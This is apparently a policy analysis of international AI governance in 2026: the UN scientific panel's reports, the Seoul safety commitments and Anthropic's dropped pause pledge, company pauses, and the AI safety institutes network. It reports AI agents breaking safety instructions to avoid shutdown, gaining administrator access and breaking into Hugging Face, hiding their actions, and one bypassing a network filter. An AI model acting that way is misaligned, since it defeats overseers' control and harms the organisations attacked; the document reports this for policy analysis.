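The members first met in March 2026 and wrote their preliminary report in about six weeks, Ressa said at the launch. In the executive summary they warned that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". They added that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that AI systems in laboratories have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

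The phrase "loss of control" appears five times in the body of the report. The table lists each occurrence, along with every passage on chemical or biological misuse.

| Part of the report | Loss of control | Chemical or biological misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Executive summary | The warning about control, without the phrase itself | The word "biotechnology", in a list of six areas of misuse |
| 2.1, measuring AI | One use, on models that deceive their testers | None |
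| 2.6, AI agents | Two uses; the first of nine points | None |
| 3.4, security, systems and environment | Two uses, each time last in a list of four | One sentence, in a box on cyberattacks |
| 3.7, governance | One remark on weak methods for keeping control | None |
| 4.1, evidence gaps | None | One of seven gaps |
| 4.2, scope | None | Military uses excluded |

Section 3 of the report has seven chapters, each on a different domain. Loss of control shares chapter 3.4 with cybersecurity, synthetic media and the environment, and appears only after bias, deception and *sycophancy*, a chatbot's habit of agreeing with its user. The environment gets a longer paragraph than loss of control, but cyberattacks get by far the most space, because the members had concrete results to describe. Anthropic's Mythos model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.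 With help from advanced models, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, up from 20 to 30 a month in 2025.

Word counts are a crude measure here, as they were for the IPCC. The members discussed loss of control most fully in section 2.6, one of eight general findings. They argued that current oversight cannot reliably detect a system that hides its abilities or intentions. They also noted that developers reportedly use AI to write 75 per cent of their new code. Some forecasters expect this to speed up progress, and the members thought it would make loss of control more likely. They ended the section by calling for liability, oversight and incident reporting strong enough to keep society from deploying systems with "a potential for catastrophic harm".

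The report covers biological weapons in less depth. The executive summary mentions them only as "biotechnology", between disinformation and financial manipulation, and many readers will miss that this could mean a pandemic. The members were more direct in section 4.1, where they wrote that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop and deploy bioengineered agents but that the extent of the risk remains poorly understood. They described keeping control of AI agents as an unsolved problem but did not list loss of control among the seven gaps.

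There are good reasons for some of this. The Assembly asked for a synthesis of existing research, and there is more research on deepfakes than on catastrophes that have not happened. Documented harms also reached more of the members' own countries. Panel member Sonia Livingstone works on children's rights, according to the United Nations' *Panel Members*, and Ressa has spent a decade reporting on disinformation. Both subjects got their own sections. Their presence may not be the reason, but a panel of 40 people from many fields will tend to divide its pages among many subjects.

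The need for agreement probably mattered too. Ressa told reporters that 40 scientists who have to agree "build toward the center", and that the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation. She therefore called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". Catastrophic risk is among the most contested subjects in AI, so the need for agreement limits what the panel says about it more than it does for most subjects.

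The co-chairs gave catastrophic risk more prominence in their own statements than the report did. In the United Nations (2026) press release, Bengio said science could not guarantee that AI would not cause catastrophic harm "either on its own or due to malicious users", and Ressa spoke of risks "to our species". A minister who read only the press release would have thought catastrophic risk was a main theme of the report.

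### A brief that was not on the list

In section 4.3 the members announced thematic briefs on subjects "including but not limited to" the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments. They named AI in space, quantum technology, courts and financial markets as possible further subjects. They did not list loss of control or biological weapons. They also offered to take on tasks set by member states, which could fill the schedule with whatever most governments want.

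But the first brief, published on 21 September 2026, was about loss of control. It covered the break-in at Hugging Face, which had become public in July, after the preliminary report came out. In the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio said researchers had long warned that people could lose control of an AI system if it had a goal that conflicted with what people wanted, it was able to pursue that goal, and nothing around it prevented it from doing so. He said all three conditions had now occurred together in a real system.

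The obvious lesson the members drew was that the people running the tests had neglected basic cybersecurity. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports that the agents used an internal software tool to coordinate across separate test runs and gained administrator access. The more serious lesson was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done.

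Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the panel members' explanation of why a system that pursues a goal in conflict with its user's is harder to fix than one that makes ordinary errors. If a system gives wrong answers because it lacks knowledge, its developer can fix this by making it more competent. But when a capable system has a conflicting goal, more competence can make the problem worse, because the system gets better at achieving that goal.

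The members distinguished what the incident showed from what might happen with more capable agents. They did not predict a severe loss of control, but they also refused to treat the uncertainty about it as evidence that the systems would stay controllable.

Several members warned against "apocalyptic" rhetoric on the day the brief came out, according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*. A journalist had asked about a former Anthropic employee who said AI developers believed their technology could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Barral answered that "investing in fear is not that helpful". She works for a company that builds frontier models and has an interest in calming fears about AI, but Bengio made a similar point. He wanted people to distinguish what scientists know from what they can only plausibly extrapolate, because anyone can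 respond to shouting by shouting back. This restraint probably makes the brief harder for sceptical governments to dismiss.

How much credit the panel deserves for the brief depends on what would have happened without the break-in, which most likely determined the subject. The July report is a better guide than the brief to the members' priorities before the incident, and it treated loss of control as one concern among many. The panel's rules did help it respond quickly. Its members published the brief about two months after the news broke, and the UN's press release states that their findings are not subject to UN review or approval.

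The effect on governments is harder to see. Guterres welcomed the brief and encouraged experts from AI companies and safety institutes to engage further with the panel. On the same day, 22 countries declared that AI must remain under human control, but the brief was so new that it is very unlikely to have prompted their declaration.

A brief on biological weapons would test the panel better, because no comparable incident has forced it to address the subject. The members have said that the evidence is poor, which is a reason to review it, and their mandate allows them to review evidence about terrorists and other private actors. For such a brief they could analyse existing research, but the resolution gives them no right to inspect a model or question a developer. They complained in July that even government experts mostly receive only the test data that developers choose to share.

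### Three scientific bodies compared

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the scope | Member governments, for each report | The Chair, within the mandate from Bletchley | The members, within the Assembly's resolution |
| Who approves the text | Governments: the summary line by line, the full report as a whole | The Chair, after comments from an advisory panel | The members, by broad consensus |
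| Frequency | A full assessment every five to seven years, plus special reports | Roughly yearly, with short updates in 2025 | Yearly, plus briefs at the members' choice |
| Funding | Mostly voluntary contributions from governments; unpaid authors | The UK government, which provides the secretariat | Existing UN resources and voluntary contributions |
| Breadth | All aspects of climate change | Emerging risks of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI |

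The UN panel has the IPCC's breadth and, like the Safety Report, is largely free from government editing. This makes the panel fast and independent, but it has no reserved place for catastrophic risk. A scope clause as narrow as the Safety Report's would have reserved one, but it would also have disappointed the developing countries that supported the panel because they wanted help with access and skills.

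The panel's weakest point may be its funding. The Assembly told the Secretary-General to support the panel "within existing resources", and Guterres complained at the launch that member states do not always pay the UN in full or on time. The panel's secretariat acknowledged that the panel could not have done its work without support from the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund. The resolution requires voluntary contributions to be public, but it does not stop a donor from offering money for a brief on a subject of the donor's choice.

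### Insurance or duplication?

Since Bengio chairs one assessment and co-chairs the other, governments may wonder why they need both. A second assessment helps keep catastrophic risk in view only if the two are unlikely to fail at the same time.

The UN panel and the Safety Report have fairly separate funding and legal bases. The panel would continue if the UK stopped paying for the report, and British officials could still fund the report if the Assembly let the panel lapse. American opposition threatens both in different ways. The Safety Report lost its American nominee in 2026 because its advisers come from governments. The two Americans on the UN panel serve in a personal capacity, and Washington's vote did not remove them.

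The two are much less independent in judgement. Bengio was already on the UN's Scientific Advisory Board when the UK commissioned him to lead the Safety Report, so the overlap predates the panel. A government that thinks he exaggerates the danger can discount both documents. If he has misjudged something, his error could reach ministers twice, and they might take the second version as confirmation of the first. The UN panel cited the 2026 Safety Report on alignment risks and the evidence dilemma, and listed it twice in its references under separate numbers.

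He has less influence over the UN panel than over the Safety Report, where he has the last word. At the UN he shares the chair with Ressa and needs the broad agreement of 40 people. The panel's July report reads like the work of a committee and has far more on languages, schools and farming than the Safety Report does. His double role also has advantages, because he knows what each group has covered and can pass on new findings quickly. To reduce the risk of repeating his mistakes, the panel could have members who did not work on the Safety Report draft the panel's passages on catastrophic risk and state where they disagree with that report.

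Some overlap in content is useful. Most governments never nominated anyone to the Safety Report's advisory panel, and some will take a warning more seriously from a body whose members they helped to appoint. The United Nations also gives all member states access to its own panel's assessments at the same time, whatever their level of technological development. The drawback is that a small number of specialists have to review much the same research twice.

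Overlap between the UN panel and the Safety Report on catastrophic risk would be safer than a strict division of subjects. Bengio's team dropped its sections on bias and the environment in 2026, partly because the UN panel has a wider remit. If the panel in turn left loss of control and biological weapons to the Safety Report, each subject would have only one assessment, and would have none if the body responsible for it closed. The panel could secure the overlap by committing to a chapter, however short, on loss of control and mass-casualty misuse in every annual report.

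The panel may have published only one comprehensive report before governments reconsider it. The Assembly can decide whether to continue the panel's terms of reference when it reviews the Global Digital Compact at the session that opens in September 2027, well before the members' terms end in February 2029. The Safety Report has no guaranteed funding for a third edition, so governments could be deciding the future of both the panel and the report at about the same time.

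## Have the Seoul commitments held developers to severe risks?

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are voluntary promises that 16 AI companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Each promised to publish a safety framework, its policy on severe risks, before the Paris summit in February 2025. Four more companies joined later.

The companies made these promises themselves, so later summit hosts could not remove severe risks from them. By the end of 2025, 12 of the 20 companies had published a framework. But leading developers have since weakened the most demanding promise, which was to stop if they could not make a model safe enough. OpenAI and Anthropic did pause some training in 2026, mostly after their models had already broken into other organisations' systems.

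### What the companies promised

The policy archive AGORA reproduces the full text in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The table lists the main promises and the discretion each one left to the company.

| Promise | Room left to the company |
|---|---|
| Assess the risks of frontier models, including before deployment | Assessment before and during training only "as appropriate" |
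| Set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable | Each company chooses its own, with government input "as appropriate" |
| Explain how safeguards will keep risks within the thresholds | No minimum safeguards |
| Do not develop or deploy a model at all if safeguards cannot keep its risks below the thresholds | The company judges how much risk remains |
| Report publicly on how it carries out the promises | It may hold back details that would increase risk, or commercial secrets whose disclosure would do disproportionate harm |

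The companies also promised to assign staff and resources to the work, and to explain how outsiders are involved in it. They agreed that their approaches "may evolve", provided they announced the changes and gave reasons. They did not define "severe risks" or appoint anyone to check whether they kept their promises.

Early supporters saw the commitments' weakness. Bengio welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but said regulation would have to accompany it, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, called the pledge close to the best one possible, but also said people paid almost no attention to what was in the existing frameworks or whether companies followed them.

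### Why a narrow pledge could last

The pledge covered only the most capable general-purpose models, so it had few opponents, like any rule aimed at a handful of companies. The signatories' main task was to produce a framework "focused on severe risks", which left little room for other subjects. They also listed good practices, such as labelling AI-generated images and helping with "the world's greatest challenges", but set no thresholds or deadlines for them.

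The companies' own policies have mostly stayed focused on severe risks. Anthropic explains in the current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that it wants the document to stay on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, and that it deals with other legal duties elsewhere. It has kept to this self-imposed scope through eight revisions.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually dropped their bans on military uses of their models between 2024 and 2026. The Seoul commitments were narrow and included nothing specific on military use, so critics of the change could not argue that the companies had broken their pledge.

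A narrow pledge also has few parties to protect it. Governments announced the Seoul commitments, but the companies wrote the frameworks, and a company can revise its own policy without asking the other signatories.

### Who published, and when

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, keeps *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a public list of the frameworks. The table combines the names on that list at the end of 2025 with the original list of signatories.

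| | Framework published | Related document only | No framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed in May 2024 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | IBM, Samsung | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |
| Joined later | Magic, Nvidia | – | 01.AI, MiniMax |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had frameworks when they signed, so the pledge mainly spread the practice to other companies. Meta published its framework, and Google revised its own, shortly before the Paris summit. An earlier version of METR's list included only a draft from Elon Musk's company xAI and nothing from Nvidia, but both later published frameworks. The update notes on the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) show that the government added the late joiners to the page on 7 February 2025, three days before the summit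 opened.

IBM summarised its existing practices without a plan for severe risks, and Samsung wrote a framework for AI that runs on devices. Samsung's choice shows that, with "severe risks" left undefined, a company could publish a document with the right title that did not address them.

Mistral, the leading French developer, missed a deadline tied to the Paris summit. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still urging it and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, to publish full frameworks. DeepSeek and other Chinese companies made similar promises in China, according to a Carnegie article that METR lists, so not signing the Seoul commitments does not prove that a developer ignores the risks.

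### What reviewers found in the frameworks

A published framework can be empty, so several groups have judged the contents. They used different methods and measured different things.

| Reviewer | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| METR, end of 2025 | Lists frameworks without grading or endorsing them | 12 of 20 signatories had published |
| The Midas Project, February 2025 | Compares the 16 original signatories' conduct with the pledge | Most fell short of it |
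| SaferAI, 2025 | Scores 12 frameworks on 65 criteria for managing risk | 8 to 35 per cent |
| Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | Seven reviewers grade nine companies, using 37 indicators in six areas | Anthropic C+; OpenAI and Google DeepMind C; xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral F |

The Midas Project, which campaigns on AI companies' conduct, published its Seoul Commitment Tracker days after the deadline. Its announcement, published in Journal of Cyber Policy as *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), named Meta, Mistral and xAI among the companies that had not met every part of the promise. Meta had published a framework by then, so the tracker applied a stricter test than METR's list. The grades are one group's opinion of how well each company wrote its policy and, where there was evidence, carried it out.

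SaferAI, a French non-profit, based its criteria on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Its *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that companies generally failed to quantify the risk they would tolerate or to specify the capability level at which they would pause. Both were central to the signatories' promises. Low scores were partly to be expected, since aviation has had decades to develop its methods and AI developers have had about two years. But a company that adopted the best practices already in its rivals' frameworks could have scored 52 per cent, which suggests that much of the shortfall was a matter of choice.

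The Future of Life Institute's grades draw mainly on public documents and a survey, which Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not answer. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out that the institute campaigns for strong action on catastrophic risk and that several of its reviewers share that view. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises developers who release models for anyone to modify, since their customers can add their own safety controls. The grades also cover matters outside the Seoul pledge, including current harms, so an F does not by itself show that a developer broke the pledge. Alibaba, which never signed it, ranked above the signatories xAI and Mistral.

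According to the institute, OpenAI's leaders can overrule the company's internal safety advisers, and it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement. The reviewers found no procedure at xAI that connects a breached threshold to a decision about deployment, so xAI could breach its own threshold and continue without breaking its own rules.

### Why Anthropic gave up its promise to pause

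Anthropic wrote the first of these frameworks in September 2023, and other companies modelled theirs on it. In it, Anthropic committed to putting stricter safeguards in place if a model passed a stated level of capability, such as giving serious help with biological weapons, and to delaying the model if those safeguards were not ready.

The arrangement did change what the company did. Anthropic (2026) says that having to meet its own standard led it to build better *classifiers*, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers, to block help with chemical and biological weapons. It has applied that standard to relevant models since May 2025. This is the company's own account, but the classifiers exist, and building them took money and staff that Anthropic could have used elsewhere.

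On 24 February 2026, three days after the New Delhi summit closed, Anthropic replaced the policy and dropped the promise to pause. It said it did so partly because the thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial didn't settle the matter, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic also said that governments had moved slowly and that one company might be unable to provide the safeguards needed for later models. It cited a RAND study's conclusion that the highest level of security against theft by states was "currently not possible".

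The new policy adds the argument that if one developer stops while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that stopped loses its influence and its ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

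This argument is serious, but Anthropic could have made it in 2023 as easily as in 2026. Its policy had always allowed exceptions, and Williams and Freund trace in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* how those exceptions broadened. The original policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival on course to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, published five months after Seoul, let it lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the same thresholds without equivalent protections.

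Many people had nonetheless understood the pause as a firm promise. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post about the change, argued that it would be odd to read an unstated exception for competitors into a promise to delay "if needed". Williams and Freund say that Anthropic failed to correct the impression that the promise was binding. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi thought the company had given up hard commitments, but that doing so openly was better than breaking them quietly later.

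Williams and Freund, of the research institute GovAI, were at first mostly negative about the rewrite and became more positive. They report a further reason for it. If crossing a threshold forces a company to stop, its staff have a motive to conclude that it hasn't been crossed. But they note that governments would have believed the warning sent by a real pause, because of what the company would be giving up, and that they will not react the same way to a published report that calls the risk high while the company goes ahead.

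Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it must explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. It also publishes a list of safety goals and grades its own progress. Readers learn more than before, including about models Anthropic uses only internally, but these reporting duties have in effect replaced any stated condition under which the company must stop in all circumstances.

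Anthropic still promises, in two situations, to delay models that could replace its entire research staff at competitive cost or roughly double the pace of AI progress. If it has a clear lead, it will hold such a model back for as long as the lead lasts. It will also hold one back if every competitor with a comparable model has strong protections and its own are weaker. Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one rival is careless. That is probably the most likely case, and it is the one where a promise to stop would matter most. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances too.

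The rewrite is consistent with one part of the Seoul pledge but seems to conflict with another. Anthropic announced the change and explained it at length, in line with the clause on evolving approaches. But it had also promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below its thresholds, and that promise is now conditional. If companies may revise away the central promise as long as they give reasons, the pledge only requires them to explain their changes.

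The Seoul signatories also agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a threshold has been breached. Anthropic's experience with biology suggests that this was too optimistic in 2024. The problem matters for every framework on METR's list, because a company that can't tell whether it has crossed a threshold can't reliably keep its promise about what happens then.

### Did the other companies follow?

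By June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or cancelled pledges to pause unilaterally, and some had made their promises depend on what competitors did. Williams and Freund had warned in the spring that other companies might use Anthropic's change as an excuse to lower their own commitments without adding reports like Anthropic's new ones.

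Some of this wording is older than the rewrite. When Google revised its framework just before the Paris summit, it said that whether it adopted the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Around the same time, Meta promised to protect its most dangerous models against theft as far as was "commercially practicable". Governments had announced an unconditional promise at Seoul, but some of the documents meant to carry it out had already made it conditional.

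The frameworks became more complete in other respects. Google DeepMind extended its framework to cover manipulation, models that pursue their own goals, and risks from models used only inside the company. Meta added provisions on loss of control. The institute noted that companies were updating their documents as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached, so the pledge may be only partly responsible for these changes.

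Anthropic narrowed its framework in February. According to Williams and Freund, the rewrite removed radiological and nuclear risks and references to cyber operations, which Anthropic had listed as a capability under assessment. Anthropic gave no explanation in the policy. Five months later, it disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations.

### What made OpenAI and Anthropic pause in 2026?

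OpenAI paused work several times after its agents attacked the Hugging Face platform in July. Its framework, which ranks dangerous capabilities as High or Critical, visibly influenced a few of these pauses. On 7 August the company said it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, and it paused internal work on the model unless the work met stricter controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and began releasing the model two days later, limiting its most dangerous cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

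This resembles what the Seoul signatories had described, since a company assessed a threshold and changed its plans. But the announcement came less than three weeks after OpenAI had traced the attack to its own agents. The framework set out the category and the response, and the attack probably made the company act more urgently. Without it, the company might have assessed Astra more slowly or kept working during the assessment.

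OpenAI's other pauses followed something an agent had already done. The company stopped some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In September, an agent in training bypassed a network filter and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press linked that pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites.

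Anthropic's case is clearer still. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), it said it had halted cyber tests with outside partners and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Its framework could hardly have required these steps, because it had no threshold for cyberattacks and its remaining promises to delay applied only to far more capable models. The break-ins it had disclosed a month earlier are the obvious explanation.

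The effect of outside pressure is harder to separate from that of the incidents, since the incidents also prompted the pressure. The August pauses came before the European Commission sent its binding questions on 29 August and before the US Senate opened its investigation of OpenAI in September. But executives could see such steps coming, and the companies had customers and reputations to protect. Investigators were already at work when the September pause happened, so pressure may have mattered more by then.

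OpenAI's decision not to release one of its models is the closest match to the Seoul promise. In late September Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that the company had shelved a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI acted on those tests before the public could use the model. The report does not make clear whether the company applied a written threshold or executives simply judged that another escape would be too damaging.

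These decisions also bear on Anthropic's argument about competition. Both companies stopped some work for weeks without any agreement that rivals would do the same, and OpenAI still launched Astra in early September. The companies could evidently withstand short pauses, but nobody has tested a year-long pause, the kind Anthropic's argument is about.

### Newer pledges: New Delhi and the White House

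Companies made the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. They promised to share anonymised findings on how people use AI, which could inform policy on jobs and skills, and to improve tests of their models in more languages and local settings. Neither promise directly addresses severe risks, though better testing in other languages could help because a safeguard that works in English may fail in Hindi. The companies set no thresholds and did not promise to withhold any model. The Seoul pledge remained in place, but the new commitments set no new deadline for it.

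President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The accord returned to the subject of dangerous capabilities. All six companies had signed the Seoul pledge, and they now promised to monitor their models for cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical risks. They also promised to ensure that the models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). That phrase is plainly a response to the events of that summer.

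Each company promised four layers of control: monitoring during training and deployment, an internal team to check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The outside check is an improvement on the Seoul commitments, under which companies only had to explain whether outsiders took part. But the signatories did not set a common testing method and the government appoints no auditor, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted.

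Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord also leaves open who counts as independent. A developer could hire the firm that designed its controls to judge them, or give an auditor a task too narrow to cover the main risks. Desai's firm sells such audits and would gain from stricter rules, but readers can confirm the gap in the accord's text.

The accord covers more specific subjects than "severe risks", and its signatories are fewer and more alike than those of the Seoul commitments. On 3 December the companies agreed to set up the internal team and hire the outside auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will "aim" to have their board committees review compliance by the January deadline. A company may therefore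 hire its auditor a month before it has the standards that the auditor is supposed to check.

The accord lacks the part of the Seoul pledge that companies found hardest to keep. Its signatories promised to fix the problems they find, but they named no level of risk at which they would hold a model back. A company could hire its auditor on time, receive a report that its newest model is dangerous, and release the model while still working on a fix. Microsoft, Amazon and the Seoul signatories outside the United States are not part of the accord.

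## Has the network of AI safety institutes kept its purpose?

An AI safety institute is a government body whose technical staff test advanced AI models and look for ways to make them less dangerous. Britain founded the first in November 2023. A year later, institutes and offices from nine countries and the EU formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

In December 2025 the members took "safety" out of the network's name and said they would concentrate on the science of measuring AI. All ten stayed. But their first joint guidance, published in July 2026, leaves out most of the tests that bear directly on catastrophic risk. The British institute does much of that testing alone, and it depends on the goodwill of American companies and the American government for access to the models.

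### From Seoul to San Francisco

Under the White House accord, each company hires its own auditor. An institute gives a government its own testers, whom the company can't choose or dismiss. The British one, now called the AI Security Institute, is part of the science ministry. Its staff study what advanced models can do and develop ways to reduce the risks. Several other national institutes run their tests on Inspect, the British institute's open-source tool, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026).

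The plan for a network dates from 21 May 2024, when leaders at the Seoul summit also adopted the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). According to Digital Policy Alert's summary, ten countries and the EU agreed to support AI safety institutes, share resources and data, and work towards common standards. The institutes launched the network in San Francisco that November. Its founding members included Kenya, which had not signed the statement, but not Germany or Italy, which had.

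The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission statement* (2024) sets four priorities: research, testing, guidance and inclusion. It lists joint testing exercises only as something the members' work "may include". When several institutes run the same test on the same model, they can check whether their results agree, and small teams can learn from larger ones. The statement also qualifies all four priorities with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", and no institute promised to share results or models with another.

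### Five changes of name

The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, the same week it declined to sign the Paris declaration. According to Cronica Web's *Keir Starmer elige seguridad de inteligencia artificial sobre preocupaciones de seguridad 'despierta'*, the institute would stop working on bias and freedom of speech and concentrate on the most serious risks. The article presented the change as a way to move closer to the Trump administration. Although the new name dropped the word "safety", the institute's mandate became more focused on catastrophic risk, at the expense of work on bias.

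The United States took a different direction when the Trump administration turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is housed at NIST, the national standards institute. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the centre to write guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems and to help industry develop voluntary standards, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026).

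About a year later, NIST also removed "Safety" from the name of the consortium of companies and universities that had advised the institute, as FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported. The consortium will now focus on measurement, innovation, adoption and promoting American AI. But NIST also restarted its task group on chemical and biological security, which the new name doesn't reflect.

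The network changed its own name between those two American decisions. At a December 2025 meeting in San Diego, hosted by the American centre, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator.

The US centre has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reported. Australia, Canada and Singapore, which are also members of the network, still have AI safety institutes.

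### Safety, risk and inclusion in the members' own words

The members' wording changed considerably in fifteen months. The table compares their mission statement with the announcement of the new name in the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, and with the AI Security Institute's February 2026 paper, *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*.

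| | Mission statement, November 2024 | Announcement, December 2025 | Consensus paper, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | To "advance AI safety" | Only in the network's old name | Only in the network's old name |
| Severe risk | "potential global risks", without examples | No mention of risk | Whether to use "risk models" is an open question |
| Inclusion | One of four priorities, covering "all regions of the world" | "benefits for everyone" | Tests should consider different languages and cultures |
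| Adoption of AI | Benefits shared among countries "at all stages of development" | Public trust is "vital to AI adoption" | Shared methods "support confident adoption" |

The network's 2024 text was not strong on catastrophic risk. It mentioned neither chemical and biological weapons nor systems that evade human oversight, though ministers in Seoul had named both six months earlier. In 2025 the members removed its general commitment to reduce harm, which a member could have used to argue that chemical and biological weapons belonged on the agenda.

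The network first treated inclusion as a priority and later as a technical requirement. In 2024 its members planned to share tools and information with countries at all levels of development. By 2026 they were asking evaluators to test in more languages, because a model's safeguards may work in one language and fail in another. Testing in more languages is useful for both safety and fairness, but it does not help a government that has no testers.

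A *risk model* is a theory of how the thing a tester measures could lead to real-world harm. For example, a tester might reason that a model which can correct mistakes in laboratory work would help a novice grow a virus, and then test for that skill. The open question about risk models matters because, without such a theory, testers cannot tell what a high score on a biology quiz implies about risk. Some participants pointed out that evaluators do not always set out to measure risk, which is true of someone who compares chatbots for a bank. But leaving the question open fits poorly with the institutes' founding purpose, which was to understand the dangers of advanced AI.

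### What the joint guidance covers

*Best Practice* (2026), the first guidance document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, covers automated tests, in which software grades a model's answers. It explains how to choose a test, get the best performance out of a model, and check the grading. It excludes other kinds of test. The table adds the danger most relevant to each kind.

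| Kind of test | What testers learn | Closest danger | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated | How well a model does on set tasks | Dangerous knowledge, as a first screen | Yes |
| Red-teaming | Whether people can get round a model's safeguards | Misuse of every kind | No |
| Agentic | What a model does with tools over a long task | Cyberattacks and loss of control | No |
| Propensity | How likely a model is to behave in a certain way | Loss of control | No |
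| Human uplift | Whether people do a task better with the model than with, say, a web search | Biological and chemical weapons | No |

The members made this choice because they were writing for *third-party evaluators*, outside firms and organisations that test models for businesses and governments, and expected newcomers to start with automated tests. They referred readers to existing advice on agents and uplift studies, and said they might cover the other areas later. The guidance also builds on a NIST draft about automated benchmarks, a subject on which the American centre had already done much of the work.

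Still, the choice shows how measurement can drift when nobody sets its purpose. The network's members warn that automation creates pressure to measure whatever a machine can easily score. They mention the risk that criminals will misuse a model for cyberattacks as one possible reason to test it, and they use a hiring tool to illustrate how an evaluator might weigh objectives. Both are legitimate uses of the method, and the guidance doesn't give the first priority over the second.

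Individual members have written papers that come closer to addressing severe risks. Canada's institute argued that evaluators should publish as much as possible about their methods but withhold sensitive details about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber tests, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). France's institute advised evaluators with limited resources to ask first which decision a test will inform and which result would change it. If the network followed that advice, it would regain much of the purpose its new name dropped, because someone would have to say which government decision the tests are for.

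### Budgets and staff

The British institute has a much larger budget than the American one. It has about £66 million a year, and the government allocated it £240 million in 2025, according to Reporter.gr's *«Μπλόκο» σε OpenAI και Anthropic πριν δώσουν νέα μοντέλα AI στη Βρετανία*. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported in November 2026 that the American centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget.

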